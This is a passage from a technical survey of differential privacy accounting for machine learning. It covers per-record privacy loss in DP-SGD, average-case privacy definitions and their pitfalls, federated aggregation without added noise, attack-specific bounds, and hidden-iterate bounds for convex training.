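| 10% of records are below | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Median | 6.7 | 0.43 |
| Average | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 90% of records are below | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Worst-case bound | 7.8 | 2.4 |

The lowest value on CIFAR-10 was 1.0, but about 35% of records reached the worst-case bound, compared with about 3% on MNIST. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks learn easy tasks quickly, after which most gradients are short.

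Records that the model fits badly tend to have a high ε. On all the datasets, the correlation between individual ε and the logarithm of the final training error was above 0.9. Groups can therefore have both lower accuracy and weaker privacy. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. When the network classified faces by gender, accuracy was lowest for Asian faces and highest for Indian faces, and the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian faces than for Indian faces.

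The spread also depends on C. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, nearly 70% of records reached the worst-case bound when C was a tenth of the median initial gradient length, but only about 2% did when C was 1.5 times the median. A larger C requires more noise for the same worst-case ε, which protects records with short gradients especially well. The added noise can also reduce accuracy, so a low typical ε may mean that C is too large.

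It is less clear what these individual values guarantee. Yu and colleagues restrict the usual inequality to a set A of outputs containing only transcripts that match the observed run up to its last step. Gaussian noise is continuous, so any exact path has probability zero, and the inequality, read literally, holds for every ε. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Gradients Look Alike*, that the accounting would be valid for a whole run only if the intermediate models were not random.

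A larger set A gives the values a clearer meaning. Let A contain every transcript on which the record's total stays within B. On these transcripts, ordinary training is identical to training with a filter that would remove this one record at B. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem therefore gives the usual inequality, with the ε that corresponds to B, for every event inside A. But this inequality doesn't limit what the adversary learns in runs where the total exceeds B, and nobody knows in advance whether it will.

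### Expectations over training runs

Thudi and colleagues bound how much a record leaks over all runs on a given dataset. They compare training on a fixed dataset X with training on X plus one particular record, so their guarantee covers only this pair of datasets.

They begin with a "sensitivity distribution", which describes how far the update moves when the record joins a random batch. If the update is the average gradient of a batch of B records, it moves by the difference between the record's gradient and the batch average, divided by B + 1, so a record that resembles many others has little effect. But DP-SGD uses the sum, which always changes by the record's own clipped gradient, even if the other records are similar. The sensitivity distribution then has a single value, Δ = ‖clip(g)‖. Similar records still improve the record's privacy indirectly, because a network that has learned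 many of them usually has a small gradient on the next one.

For DP-SGD with sampling probability q and a whole-number order α of at least 2, the loss at one step is at most

(1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ_{k=0}^{α} binom(α, k) (1 − q)^{α−k} q^k exp((k² − k)Δ²/(2σ²C²)),

where binom(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. At α = 2 this becomes ln(1 + q²(e^{Δ²/(σC)²} − 1)). With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is about 1.7 × 10^-4 for a gradient of length C and 1.0 × 10^-6 for one of length C/10, about 170 times less.

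The next task is to combine the steps. Standard composition uses the worst iterate at each step. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem uses the worst total over all paths, but without a filter this may be no smaller, because the noise could push the record's gradient to length C at every step. Thudi and colleagues replace the worst iterate by an expectation over training runs. After some rearrangement, their bound for T steps is

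R_α(transcripts) ≤ Σ_t (1/s_t) · ln E[exp(s_t · R_{α_t}(step t))],

with α_t = 1 + (α − 1)(p/(p − 1))^{T−t} and s_t = p(α_t − 1). R_{α_t}(step t) is the loss at step t given the current iterate, and p can be any number above 1. The full guarantee takes the larger of two results, one with the expectation over runs on X and the other over runs that include the record.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Integrating over the final update leaves the privacy ratio of the earlier steps multiplied by a factor that depends on the iterate before that update. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of this product using separate averages of powers of the ratio and the factor. This requires a higher order α for the earlier steps. Repeating the argument gives one term for each step.

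If p = 2, the order roughly doubles with every step back from the end, which makes this choice useless for a long run. A larger p slows this growth but gives more weight to bad runs, and as p grows without limit, the expectation approaches the worst case. In their experiments, Thudi and colleagues set p to three times the number of steps.

Even with that choice, the theorem's result is far from an ordinary average. The record in the earlier example has a gradient of length C/20 in 99% of runs and C in the remaining 1%. With full batches, σ = 10, 100 steps and α = 8, its average privacy loss at the last step is about 1% of the worst case, but the theorem gives about 95%. The probability of the runs with length C would have to fall to around 10^-37 before they stopped affecting the theorem's figure.

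Thudi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with enough noise for a worst-case ε of 10, and usually estimated the expectations from ten runs. For many records the resulting bound was well below the standard one, and for some it was more than ten times lower. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training, and the bound improved more for correctly classified records than for misclassified ones. In the first few steps the new bound can exceed the standard one, because gradients are still long and the theorem uses a higher order at those steps. In the example with 100 steps, a gradient of length C at the first step adds about a third more to the bound than under standard accounting.

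These figures are estimates, not proved bounds for each record. Thudi and colleagues report narrow 95% confidence intervals for most records and argue that few runs are needed because the worst case limits every term. But ten runs would usually miss an event that has a 1% probability, and such an event could raise the bound almost to the worst case. The results are good evidence that typical runs leak little about many records, but weaker evidence about rare runs.

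They also studied updates that use the average gradient. Their bound for a single step fell by more than a factor of ten in the middle and late stages of training, and larger batches lowered it further. The worst case is much less favorable because a batch may contain only one or two records, so the sensitivity of the average is C. Dividing the sum by a fixed expected batch size reduces the sensitivity to C divided by that size, so trainers use the sum.

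### How to use individual values

Publishing even a low individual ε can leak information about the person it describes, because the value depends on that person's data. Publishing a value of 1.0 for one CIFAR-10 photograph and 7.8 for another would reveal which was harder for the model to learn. Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only their own value. In their method, this reveals nothing more about the others, because each person could calculate their value from the transcript and their own record. A value that depends on the whole dataset would need more care.

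Trainers can also publish noisy summaries of the individual ε values. Using an additional ε of 0.1, Yu and colleagues estimated the average on MNIST as 0.681, close to the true average of 0.686.

Acting on the values is riskier than calculating them. Thudi and colleagues distinguish an internal audit, which leaves the released model unchanged, from an audit whose results alter the training. If a trainer calculates each record's ε, deletes the records with the highest values and trains again, the choice of deletions makes the new model depend on private data in a way the original guarantee doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues point out that deletions can also weaken the privacy of the remaining records, and that giving more weight to groups with poor accuracy, a common remedy for unfairness, would increase those groups' privacy loss.

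The individual bounds of Thudi and colleagues also require that the adversary can't choose the other training records. If an adversary adds records that lengthen the target's gradient, a low bound calculated for the original dataset no longer applies.

None of these methods justifies adding less noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average ε was 5.9, but more than a third of the records were at the worst-case limit of 7.8. If the trainer lowered σ until the average reached 7.8, ε would rise above 7.8 for those records, which are mostly the ones the model already fits worst.

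## Guarantees averaged over a data distribution

Some researchers have weakened the definition of differential privacy, which per-record accounting leaves unchanged. They treat records as random draws from a distribution and limit the leakage only for typical draws, so an improbable record no longer determines how much noise everyone needs. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, a post on a website for researchers in the field, calls this approach especially tempting because statisticians routinely assume a distribution.

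### Three weaker definitions

With δ = 0, the standard definition requires the logarithm of p(h | D)/p(h | D′) to stay below ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output h. Each weaker definition replaces at least one "every" with a probability or an expectation.

*Random Differential Privacy* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2011) considers n + 1 records drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Dataset D contains the first n records, and D′ is the same except that the last record drawn replaces the nth. With probability at least 1 − γ over these draws, the differential privacy inequality must hold for every output event.

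*On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) also averages over the outputs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions with densities p and q, which is the expected value of log(p/q) when the output is drawn from p. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and centres μ apart, the divergence is μ²/2. An algorithm is ε-on-average KL-private if the expected divergence between its output distributions on D and D′ is at most ε, where D is a random dataset and D′ is D with one record replaced by a fresh draw.

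*Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2020) treats only the record that differs between the two datasets as random. The strong form of its definition requires that the privacy loss be at least ε with probability no more than δ, over both the algorithm's noise and the draw of that record. The other records may be anything, although the method for calculating ε assumes that they come from the same distribution.

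| Definition | Other records | Differing record | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, δ = 0 | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case |
| Random differential privacy | All but a share γ of draws | All but a share γ of draws | Worst case |
| On-average KL-privacy | Expectation | Expectation | Expectation |
| Bayesian differential privacy | Worst case | Probability | Probability |

### What the weaker definitions buy

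Hall and colleagues use their definition to publish histograms. The usual private histogram adds noise to the share of the n records in each of k cells, including the empty ones. Its total error is of order k/(εn), and they prove that no differentially private histogram can improve on that order in the worst case. Their alternative reports empty cells as zero and adds noise only to the occupied ones. With 100,000 records, ε = 1, and 1,000 cells of which ten are occupied, the expected error falls from about 0.02 to 0.0002.

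Their proof requires γ to be at least 2k/n, which is 2% here. That allowance covers people who are alone in a cell. If such a person left the dataset, the published value would become exactly zero. Hall and colleagues call the definition a "radical weakening" and say they are not proposing it as a replacement for differential privacy.

On-average KL-privacy has a close connection to overfitting. Let ℓ(z, h) be the error of model h on record z, and consider an algorithm that picks h with probability proportional to exp(−Σℓ(z_i, h) − r(h)), where r does not depend on the data. If a fresh record z replaces z_1, the logarithm of the density ratio is

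ℓ(z, h) − ℓ(z_1, h) + a difference between two normalising constants.

The constants cancel on average because D and D′ have the same distribution, leaving the expected error on a new record minus the expected error on a training record. This difference is the generalisation gap, so the average leakage equals the gap for these algorithms. DP-SGD does not generally pick its model this way, so the equality may not hold for it.

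Bayesian differential privacy can give neural networks a much smaller ε than standard differential privacy does. Triastcyn and Faltings trained with DP-SGD and reported ε = 0.76 on CIFAR-10, compared with an ε of 8.0 under standard differential privacy at the same accuracy of 73%. On MNIST the figures were 0.95 and 2.2. An ε of 0.76 limits the precision of an attacker's guess to 68%, while an ε of 8.0 allows near certainty.

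The two values of ε are given at different values of δ, 10^-5 for the standard definition and 10^-10 for the Bayesian one. For each possible record, there is some probability that the privacy loss exceeds 0.76. If these probabilities average at most 10^-10 over records, then a randomly drawn record has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a probability above 10^-5. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the expected number of images with a probability above 10^-5 is at most 0.5.

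That conclusion holds only if the average is correct, and nobody knows the true distribution of the data. Triastcyn and Faltings estimate the average from a sample of gradients and add a safety margin proportional to the sample's standard deviation. They put the chance of underestimating the average at 10^-15.

### A rare record

Consider an algorithm that publishes a sum plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A record contributes 10 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise contributes nothing. Adding or removing a common record changes nothing, while for a rare record μ = 10 and the KL divergence is 50. The average divergence is 50/10,000, or 0.005. (Wang and colleagues replace a record instead of removing it, so either the old or the new one may be rare, and their average is about 0.01.)

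Rare records have little protection, even though the average of 0.005 looks very private and is the same as if every record had μ = 0.1. An adversary who knows the other records can subtract them and answer "in" whenever the result is above 5. For a rare record, this test is wrong about three times in ten million. It exposes about 100 people in a population of one million.

The algorithm satisfies random differential privacy with ε = 0 and γ = 0.0002, because the two datasets usually produce identical output distributions. It also satisfies Bayesian differential privacy for any positive ε if δ is 10^-4. At δ = 10^-10, however, ε would have to exceed 90, so Bayesian differential privacy accounts for the rare record if δ is far below the record's frequency.

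An estimate from a sample may still miss the rare record, because a sample of 1,000 records contains none about 90% of the time. All the sampled values are then equal, so their standard deviation and the safety margin are both zero, and the formula gives a privacy cost of zero. The stated failure probability of 10^-15 assumes that sample averages behave as they would for a well-behaved distribution, and this assumption fails when one rare value dominates the average.

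The same exposure can build up over many training steps that each look harmless. Suppose the rare record contributes only 0.3 to each noisy update. One update gives μ = 0.3, and an adversary who initially considers membership and non-membership equally likely guesses correctly 56% of the time. After 1,000 published updates, μ is 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5, and the adversary is almost never wrong. The average KL divergence adds up correctly over the steps, but it stays tiny, growing from 0.0000045 to 0.0045, because only one record in 10,000 is affected.

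### Processing and repetition

Random differential privacy still holds after post-processing, because whenever the inequality holds for a pair of datasets, it holds for every set of outputs, including any set that later processing merges into a single result. On-average KL-privacy also still holds, because processing can't increase a KL divergence.

The strong form of Bayesian differential privacy can fail after the output is processed. Suppose one output has probability 0.5 under dataset D and 0.2501 under D′, and another has probability 0.001 under D and zero under D′. The guarantee holds with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.001, because only the rare output has a probability ratio above 2. If someone merges the two outputs, the ratio becomes 0.501/0.2501, just above 2, and this merged output occurs in about half of all runs on D. Triastcyn and Faltings therefore use the strong form only for accounting.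 They state the final guarantee in a weaker form that, like the usual (ε, δ) inequality, applies to sets of outputs and still holds after processing.

Composition is harder. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) distinguishes independent composition from adaptive composition, in which later algorithms may depend on earlier outputs. Hall and colleagues prove that ε and γ add up for independent releases. Training needs adaptive composition, and adding γ over many steps soon makes the guarantee useless. A γ of 0.0002 per step becomes 0.2 after 1,000 steps, even if the same few records are at risk at every step.

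Wang and colleagues state that when a second algorithm uses the output of a first, their ε values for on-average KL-privacy add up if the second is private for every fixed output of the first. In this condition, the dataset is drawn afresh for each fixed output. When the algorithms are run, however, the first output depends on the same dataset that the second algorithm uses, so the rule can fail.

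In one counterexample, a dataset holds 1,000 records, each with a code drawn at random from a million possibilities. The first algorithm tosses a coin and publishes either the code of a randomly chosen record or a completely random code. Its average KL divergence is about 0.0035. The second algorithm counts the records with the published code, multiplies the count by 10 and adds noise with standard deviation 1. For any code fixed in advance, a match is unlikely, and the average divergence is 0.0001. The rule gives a total of about 0.0036. But half the time, the published code belongs to someone in the dataset, whom the second release then exposes, so the true total is about 0.029, eight times as much.

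A correct calculation averages each step jointly over datasets and the earlier updates those datasets produce. This is harder than testing the algorithm at fixed parameters, because the parameters reached during training depend on the data.

The composition theorem for Bayesian differential privacy holds the differing record fixed throughout training. At each step, it raises the record's exponential privacy cost to the power T, the number of steps, before averaging over records, so a record that leaks a little at every step counts heavily in the average. In the example with contributions of 0.3, the exact calculation would reveal the problem, but an estimate from a sample without rare records would again give zero.

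### What the adversary learns along the way

An average depends on what the adversary believes about the data, and each update can change those beliefs. Suppose an adversary knows that Alice took part in the training and initially believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her record is one of the rare ones that contribute 0.3. If her record is rare, a typical set of 100 updates raises that probability to about 0.9%, and 400 updates raise it to 99.98%. After those 400 updates, the average divergence of the next update is 0.045, ten thousand times the 0.0000045 under the original beliefs.

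Worst-case composition avoids this problem because it already assumes that the adversary knows both candidate datasets. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the limit on how much one person's record can change an adversary's conclusions holds whatever the adversary believed beforehand.

An average that assumes independent draws is also unreliable when records are related. In the noisy sum with contributions of 10, replacing one record gives an average divergence of about 0.01, and replacing three independent records gives about 0.03. If the three belong to relatives who always share the rare trait, the average is 0.09 because their contributions change together. A worst-case bound for one record extends predictably to such a group, since three contributions can move the sum at most three times as far as one. Neither kind of guarantee stops an adversary from learning about Alice through relatives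 whose records resemble hers.

### Other people's data as noise

If the adversary is uncertain about most of the data, an algorithm might need no added noise. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the example of a referendum in which an attacker knows all but 1% of the votes, leaving 100,000 unknown. If these votes are independent and evenly split, their total has a standard deviation of about 158. One person's vote changes the total by 1, so μ is roughly 0.006 even though the published result is exact.

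This protection can disappear with a second exact release. If officials publish the count again after adding one late ballot, the difference between the two totals is that person's vote. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) similarly proves that two algorithms can each prevent an attacker from describing exactly one person in a dataset, yet fail to do so when combined. The same can happen with exact counts that are individually safe, once their number grows faster than log n.

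Federated learning with secure aggregation also publishes an exact sum every round. Earlier work treated the other users' updates as noise and bounded the mutual information between one user's data and the sum. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. For N users, a model with d parameters and batches of size B, the bound for one round is

c · d/((N − 1)B) + (d/2) · log(N/(N − 1)),

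where c is a constant. It holds if the users' data are independent and identically distributed, and if each update can be rewritten as a combination of independent random components.

The bound shrinks as more users join but grows with the size of the model. With 1,000 users and a million parameters, the last term alone is about 500 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Identifying one record among a million takes only about 14 nats, so the bound guarantees little privacy for a model of that size, even on average.

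Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, asked whether such a sum could also satisfy differential privacy. They start from a counterexample with four users, in which the last quarter of the update is zero for three users and non-zero for the fourth. If changing one of the fourth user's records changes those entries, the server sees the exact difference, because the other three updates are zero there. This could also happen in a keyboard model, where some of the parameters for a rare word may change only if somebody has typed it. The mutual information can still be low if such cases are improbable.

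Zhang and colleagues prove that a guarantee can be useful only if every gradient a changed record could produce is a weighted sum of gradients already in the system. Otherwise, the change could move the aggregate in a direction that was impossible before. A large network can't normally meet this condition because it has more parameters than there are training records, so the existing gradients don't span every direction.

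Ordinary random batches do not guarantee privacy even when their randomness covers every direction, because they allow only a finite number of possible sums and a changed record can produce a new one. Zhang and colleagues obtain a guarantee if each user weights the records with Gaussian random numbers and the resulting noise reaches every direction. The guarantee improves as the variance in the least noisy direction grows. They also prove a version for gradients that all lie in a smaller space, but checking that they do would require inspecting the individual gradients that secure aggregation hides.

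Their practical alternative adds noise only in directions where the existing randomness is too weak. In tests on MNIST with 50 users, it was more accurate than adding noise in all directions with ordinary random batches, but less accurate than doing so with full batches. It was also the slowest of the three methods. They conclude that federated learning still needs added noise.

### Bounds on particular attacks

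Another way to get a smaller number is to specify the attack while keeping the worst case over records. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) does this for an adversary who sees every iterate. It uses Bayes security, which is 1 minus the adversary's greatest possible advantage, so a value of 1 means the adversary learns nothing.

*Bayes Security* (2020) describes the measure as a middle way between worst-case and average-case metrics. It averages over the algorithm's outputs, but for the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. In a membership attack, the secrets are two candidate records, one of which was in the training data. For T steps of DP-SGD with sampling probability q, Cherubin and colleagues approximate the greatest advantage by

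erf(q√T/(√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the advantage is about 20 percentage points, so the adversary picks the right record 60% of the time. The formula replaces the complicated effect of random batches with a single normal distribution, as if the record contributed a share q of its gradient at every step.

The error term for this replacement in their theorem can be large. By the calculation in their proof, the error for each of the two distributions is at most about √(qT)/(2σ), which is 1.25 in this example. Advantage cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound here. In numerical tests with q = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, however, the formula was within about 0.01 of a precise accountant for up to 50 epochs. It is a quick way to choose settings, but the final guarantee should come from an accountant.

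Cherubin and colleagues also study attribute inference, in which the adversary knows most of a record and wants to find one missing value. In principle, changing that value could reverse a gradient of length C, so no general bound can be better than the one for membership. They therefore measure the effect of changing the value during training. For every record in a batch, they try all possible values of the attribute and find the largest difference between the resulting gradients. The bound uses the largest difference in the batch.

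| Dataset and hidden attribute | Bayes security, membership | Bayes security, attribute | Success rate, membership | Success rate, attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), age | 0.88 | 0.93 | 56% | 53% |
| Purchase, one product | 0.87 | 0.99 | 57% | 51% |

The success rates assume two equally likely secrets. If participation is already public, as in a census, the attribute inference figures may be the relevant ones. These figures apply only to the chosen attribute and to the gradients measured in one training run. The method is also slow when an attribute has many values, although an approximate version cut the extra computing time by about a factor of ten.

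Advantage can be low even when an algorithm makes rare but certain disclosures. An algorithm that publishes one of 10,000 records at random has a Bayes security of 0.9999, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that it also satisfies definitions based on mutual information. The problem is milder for DP-SGD but still visible at low false-positive rates. In one of Cherubin and colleagues' examples, Bayes security gave an upper bound of 3.8% on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, while a full analysis of the trade-off gave 1.2%.

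### Population risk and the individual

An organisation that holds data on a million people may want to know how many of them a release would expose, which it can't learn from a worst-case bound. Two systems may both have a worst-case μ of 10, even though one exposes 100 people and the other exposes everyone. The organisation can use an average to choose between them. The link between average guarantees and generalisation is also useful, because a model that performs much better on its training records than on new ones may have memorised some of them.

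One can also argue for using averages to decide how much noise to add. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, object that differential privacy adds as much noise to common records as to rare ones, even though common records are already hard to single out. They argue that a small ε makes the results too inaccurate for many uses, while a large ε guarantees so little that the actual risk has to be measured afterwards. Triastcyn and Faltings add that most participants can't learn their own, much smaller risk from a large worst-case ε.

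But people usually agree to share their data based on a promise about their own privacy. The person whose record contributes 10 gains nothing from the safety of the other 9,999. She may also know that she is unusual, for instance because she has a rare disease, so the population average doesn't describe her risk. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, and may look for people like her.

An average can improve even when no one is better protected. In the noisy-sum example, suppose the organisation enrols ten times as many people and all the new records contribute zero. The average divergence falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, but each rare record is as exposed as before.

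Triastcyn and Faltings propose calculating both guarantees for the same training run as a compromise. On CIFAR-10, a trainer could keep the noise required for a standard ε of 8.0 and report the lower Bayesian figure to describe the privacy of typical images. An unusual image would still have the standard guarantee, as long as the trainer did not use the Bayesian figure to justify reducing the noise.

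## Convex training with only the final model released

Hiding the intermediate iterates can lower the privacy bound without averaging over records or datasets. The guarantee still covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output event, but it assumes the adversary sees only the final weights. The main results are for convex losses, such as the loss used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

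### How later noise hides an earlier difference

Suppose two training runs start from parameter vectors a distance r apart and then use the same data. Each update takes a gradient step and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ηs to the parameters, where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. The adversary sees only the final parameters of one run and has to guess which of the two starting points it came from.

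A step is contractive if it never moves two parameter vectors further apart. Gradient steps on a convex loss are contractive if the loss is M-smooth (its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved) and η is at most 2/M. In the worst case, a contractive step shifts both vectors by the same amount and leaves them r apart. After T such steps, the accumulated noise has standard deviation ηs√T, so μ = r/(ηs√T). The Rényi divergence between the two resulting normal distributions is αμ²/2 = αr²/(2Tη²s²).

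*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves that this value is an upper bound for every sequence of contractive steps. The proof uses a shifted divergence, which is the smallest Rényi divergence between the two runs after the analyst moves the outcomes of one run by up to a distance z. At the start, z = r makes the two runs coincide, so the shifted divergence is zero. A contractive step can't increase it. At each noise step, the analyst can reduce z by an amount a, which adds αa²/(2η²s²) to the bound on the divergence. Reducing z by r/T at each of the T steps brings it to zero at the end, and the added terms sum to the stated value.

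If the two runs use different data at some step, z grows by the resulting difference between their updates, and later noise has to cover that difference too. With a published transcript, the analyst needs to know how far apart the two gradients can be at each step, given the same earlier iterates. When only the final model is released, the analyst instead needs to know how far apart two whole runs can end up and how much noise the trainer adds as they diverge.

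Feldman and colleagues apply this to a single pass over n records, one per step, where no gradient is longer than L and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. Replacing record t moves the runs apart by at most 2ηL, and n + 1 − t noise steps remain to cover the difference. The Rényi loss for that record is therefore at most

2αL²/(s²(n + 1 − t)).

The first record's bound is 1/n of the last record's. Unlike the privacy gain from random batches, this gain doesn't require a random or secret order. But only one step's noise protects the last record, so the guarantee for the dataset as a whole doesn't improve.

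One remedy is to finish training on public records. Another is to stop at a random step, so that any given record is unlikely to be among the last ones used. With enough noise at each step, random stopping reduces every record's bound to about 2 ln(n)/n of the last record's original bound, or 0.2% for n = 10,000. The calculation averages only over the algorithm's random stopping step, so the guarantee still holds for every record.

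### A bound that stops growing

Over many passes, a record keeps pushing the two runs apart. Until 2022, the bounds for ordinary convex losses grew with the number of steps, and nobody knew whether the leakage did too. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that it stops growing if the parameters stay within a bounded region. They analyse the update

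θ_{t+1} = Π[θ_t − η(G_t + Z_t)],

where G_t is the average gradient of a random batch, Z_t is Gaussian noise, and Π moves the result to the nearest point of a convex set of permitted parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Maximum length of a record's gradient | 1 |
| D | Diameter of the permitted set | 1 |
| η | Learning rate | 0.1 |
| n | Number of records | 10,000 |
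| T | Number of steps | Varies |
| b | Batch size | Any |
| s | Standard deviation of each coordinate of Z_t | Any |

Up to a constant factor, the Rényi loss of the final model is at most

(αL²/(n²s²)) · min(T, Dn/(Lη)).

In the notation of DP-SGD, with C = L, the noise multiplier is σ = bs/L and the sampling probability is q = b/n. The first factor is then αq²/σ², so before the threshold the bound grows as it does under composition. In the example, the bound stops growing after about 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 steps. Because the threshold is a number of steps, training reaches it after ten passes through the data with batches of one record and after 1,000 passes with batches of 100.

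The proof has three parts. The first discards everything before the last R steps. Both runs are inside the permitted set at that point, so they are at most D apart, however different they were until then.

The second part of the proof deals with the record that differs. Altschuler and Talwar treat the noisy gradients of the last R steps as if the trainer had published them, and add up the privacy loss with the usual accounting for random batches, for a total of about αL²R/(n²s²). The rest of the proof can then assume that both runs use the same data.

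This leaves two runs that start up to D apart and receive identical updates for R steps. Amplification by iteration bounds their divergence by αD²/(2η²s²R). The second and third parts both require noise, so the proof splits each step's noise into two independent portions, which changes the result only by a constant factor.

A larger R raises the second cost and lowers the third. Without constants, and in units of αL²/s², the costs in the example are as follows:

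| R | Differing record, R/n² | Starting distance, D²/(η²L²R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The best choice is R = Dn/(Lη) = 100,000, and the total doesn't depend on how long training ran before that.

With full batches, the constants are easy to restore because the same noise can cover both differences. The noise in the last R steps has to cover a distance of D plus R shifts of 2ηL/n, and the best R gives a Rényi bound of 4αDL/(ηns²). The composition bound reaches this value after 200,000 steps. With a noise multiplier of 900, this value is the Rényi loss of a Gaussian mechanism with μ of about 1. After two million steps, the bound for the transcript is μ = 3.1, while the bound for the final model is still about 1.

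### What each assumption does

Convexity, smoothness and the limit on η together make each step contractive. If the loss is non-convex, a gradient step can push two nearby parameter vectors apart. This can also happen if the loss is convex but has a sharp corner. For example, with the loss |θ| and η = 0.1, one step moves two runs from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, increasing the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.18. Trainers can avoid this by smoothing the loss slightly.

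The gradient limit L bounds how much one record can change an update. Smoothness and a bounded set already imply a limit of MD, so L isn't strictly a separate assumption, but it may be much smaller than MD. For random batches, the closed formula also requires a noise multiplier above about 11 and an order α that isn't too large. Outside that range, the bound can be computed numerically.

The diameter D limits how far apart the runs can get. Altschuler and Talwar consider a bounded diameter a mild condition, since accuracy guarantees for convex training depend on a similar limit.

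The intermediate models have to stay secret for the whole run. If the trainer publishes a checkpoint every 100,000 steps, each stretch of training starts from a point the adversary knows, and the privacy losses of the stretches add up. In the example, the bound then grows in proportion to T again.

The adversary may choose any records whose losses satisfy these conditions. It may still target the most exposed record and know all the others. A person with unusual data therefore has the same guarantee as everyone else, which the average-case definitions don't provide.

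### Linear losses without a boundary

If the parameters are not restricted to a bounded set, hiding the iterates may not improve privacy. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so it is convex and perfectly smooth, and the shift at each step does not depend on the current parameters. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) works out the privacy of DP-SGD for linear losses, with neighbouring datasets that differ by adding or removing a record.

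With full batches, this is the earlier case of a gradient that points the same way at every step. The total change in the weights gives the adversary the sum of all T noisy gradients, so for a record whose gradient has length C,

μ = √T/σ.

This is exactly the value for the transcript. Amplification by iteration doesn't help because the record causes a new shift at every step, which uses up that step's noise. (The equality requires full batches. With random ones, the final sum no longer shows which steps used the record.)

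Altschuler and Talwar use nearly the same example, but with a boundary, to show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. They confine one parameter to an interval of length D and set every loss to zero, except for one record in one dataset, whose loss has constant slope L. Training on the other dataset is a symmetric random walk, while training on the one with this record drifts to one side by ηL/n per step on average. The drift crosses the interval in about Dn/(Lη) steps. After that, the boundary stops the drift, and further steps add no more evidence of which dataset was used.

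The proof of this lower bound requires s² to be at most DL/(750ηn), so that noise doesn't overwhelm the drift. Putting this limit into the upper bound gives at least 750α, which is almost no privacy. Above the limit, the upper bound remains valid, but this proof doesn't show that it is tight. Altschuler and Talwar did not try to optimise the constants, so the lower bound may also hold with more noise than the proof allows.

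### Curvature instead of a boundary

A boundary is unnecessary if the loss curves upward strongly enough in every direction. A loss is m-strongly convex if it is still convex after subtracting m‖θ‖²/2. With a small enough learning rate η, each gradient step on such a loss multiplies the distance between two runs by at most c = 1 − ηm, so the effect of earlier differences shrinks with every step.

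Suppose each record's loss is m‖θ‖²/2 plus a linear term with slope at most L, with m = η = 0.1. Then c = 0.99, and a difference halves in about 69 steps. With full batches, every iterate follows a normal distribution, so the privacy of the final model can be calculated exactly. In the worst case,

μ = (2L/(ns)) · √[(1 + c)(1 − c^T)/((1 − c)(1 + c^T))],

where 2L/(ns) is the value for one step if a record is replaced. As T grows, μ approaches 14.1 times that value. The transcript's μ grows as √T and passes this limit after 199 steps, far sooner than the 100,000 steps in the bounded example.

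Researchers first proved bounds of this kind for general strongly convex losses by analysing a continuous-time process. Noisy gradient descent approximates Langevin diffusion, the motion of a particle that moves downhill while random forces push it around. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) tracks the Rényi divergence between two such processes whose datasets differ in one record. The differing record increases the divergence at a limited rate, while the noise reduces it at a rate that grows with the divergence, so the divergence eventually levels off.

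For full batches and the notation used here, their bound is

(8αL²/(mηn²s²)) · (1 − e^{−mηT/2}).

In the example, this levels off at the value composition reaches after 400 steps, twice the exact result.

The method doesn't transfer well to small batches, because it treats a record as if it affected every step. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) accounts for the extra protection from steps that don't use the record. In an example with a strongly convex loss and 50 records in 25 fixed batches of two, each use of a record adds 0.005α to the Rényi privacy loss, so composition gives 0.5α after 100 passes. Their theorem gives only about 0.0009α for a record in the first batch and 0.0058α for one in the last. The last batch is again the most exposed, because almost no noise follows it. Ye and Shokri also prove bounds for batches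 drawn at random, and note that the privacy loss under composition is small if training finishes within a few passes.

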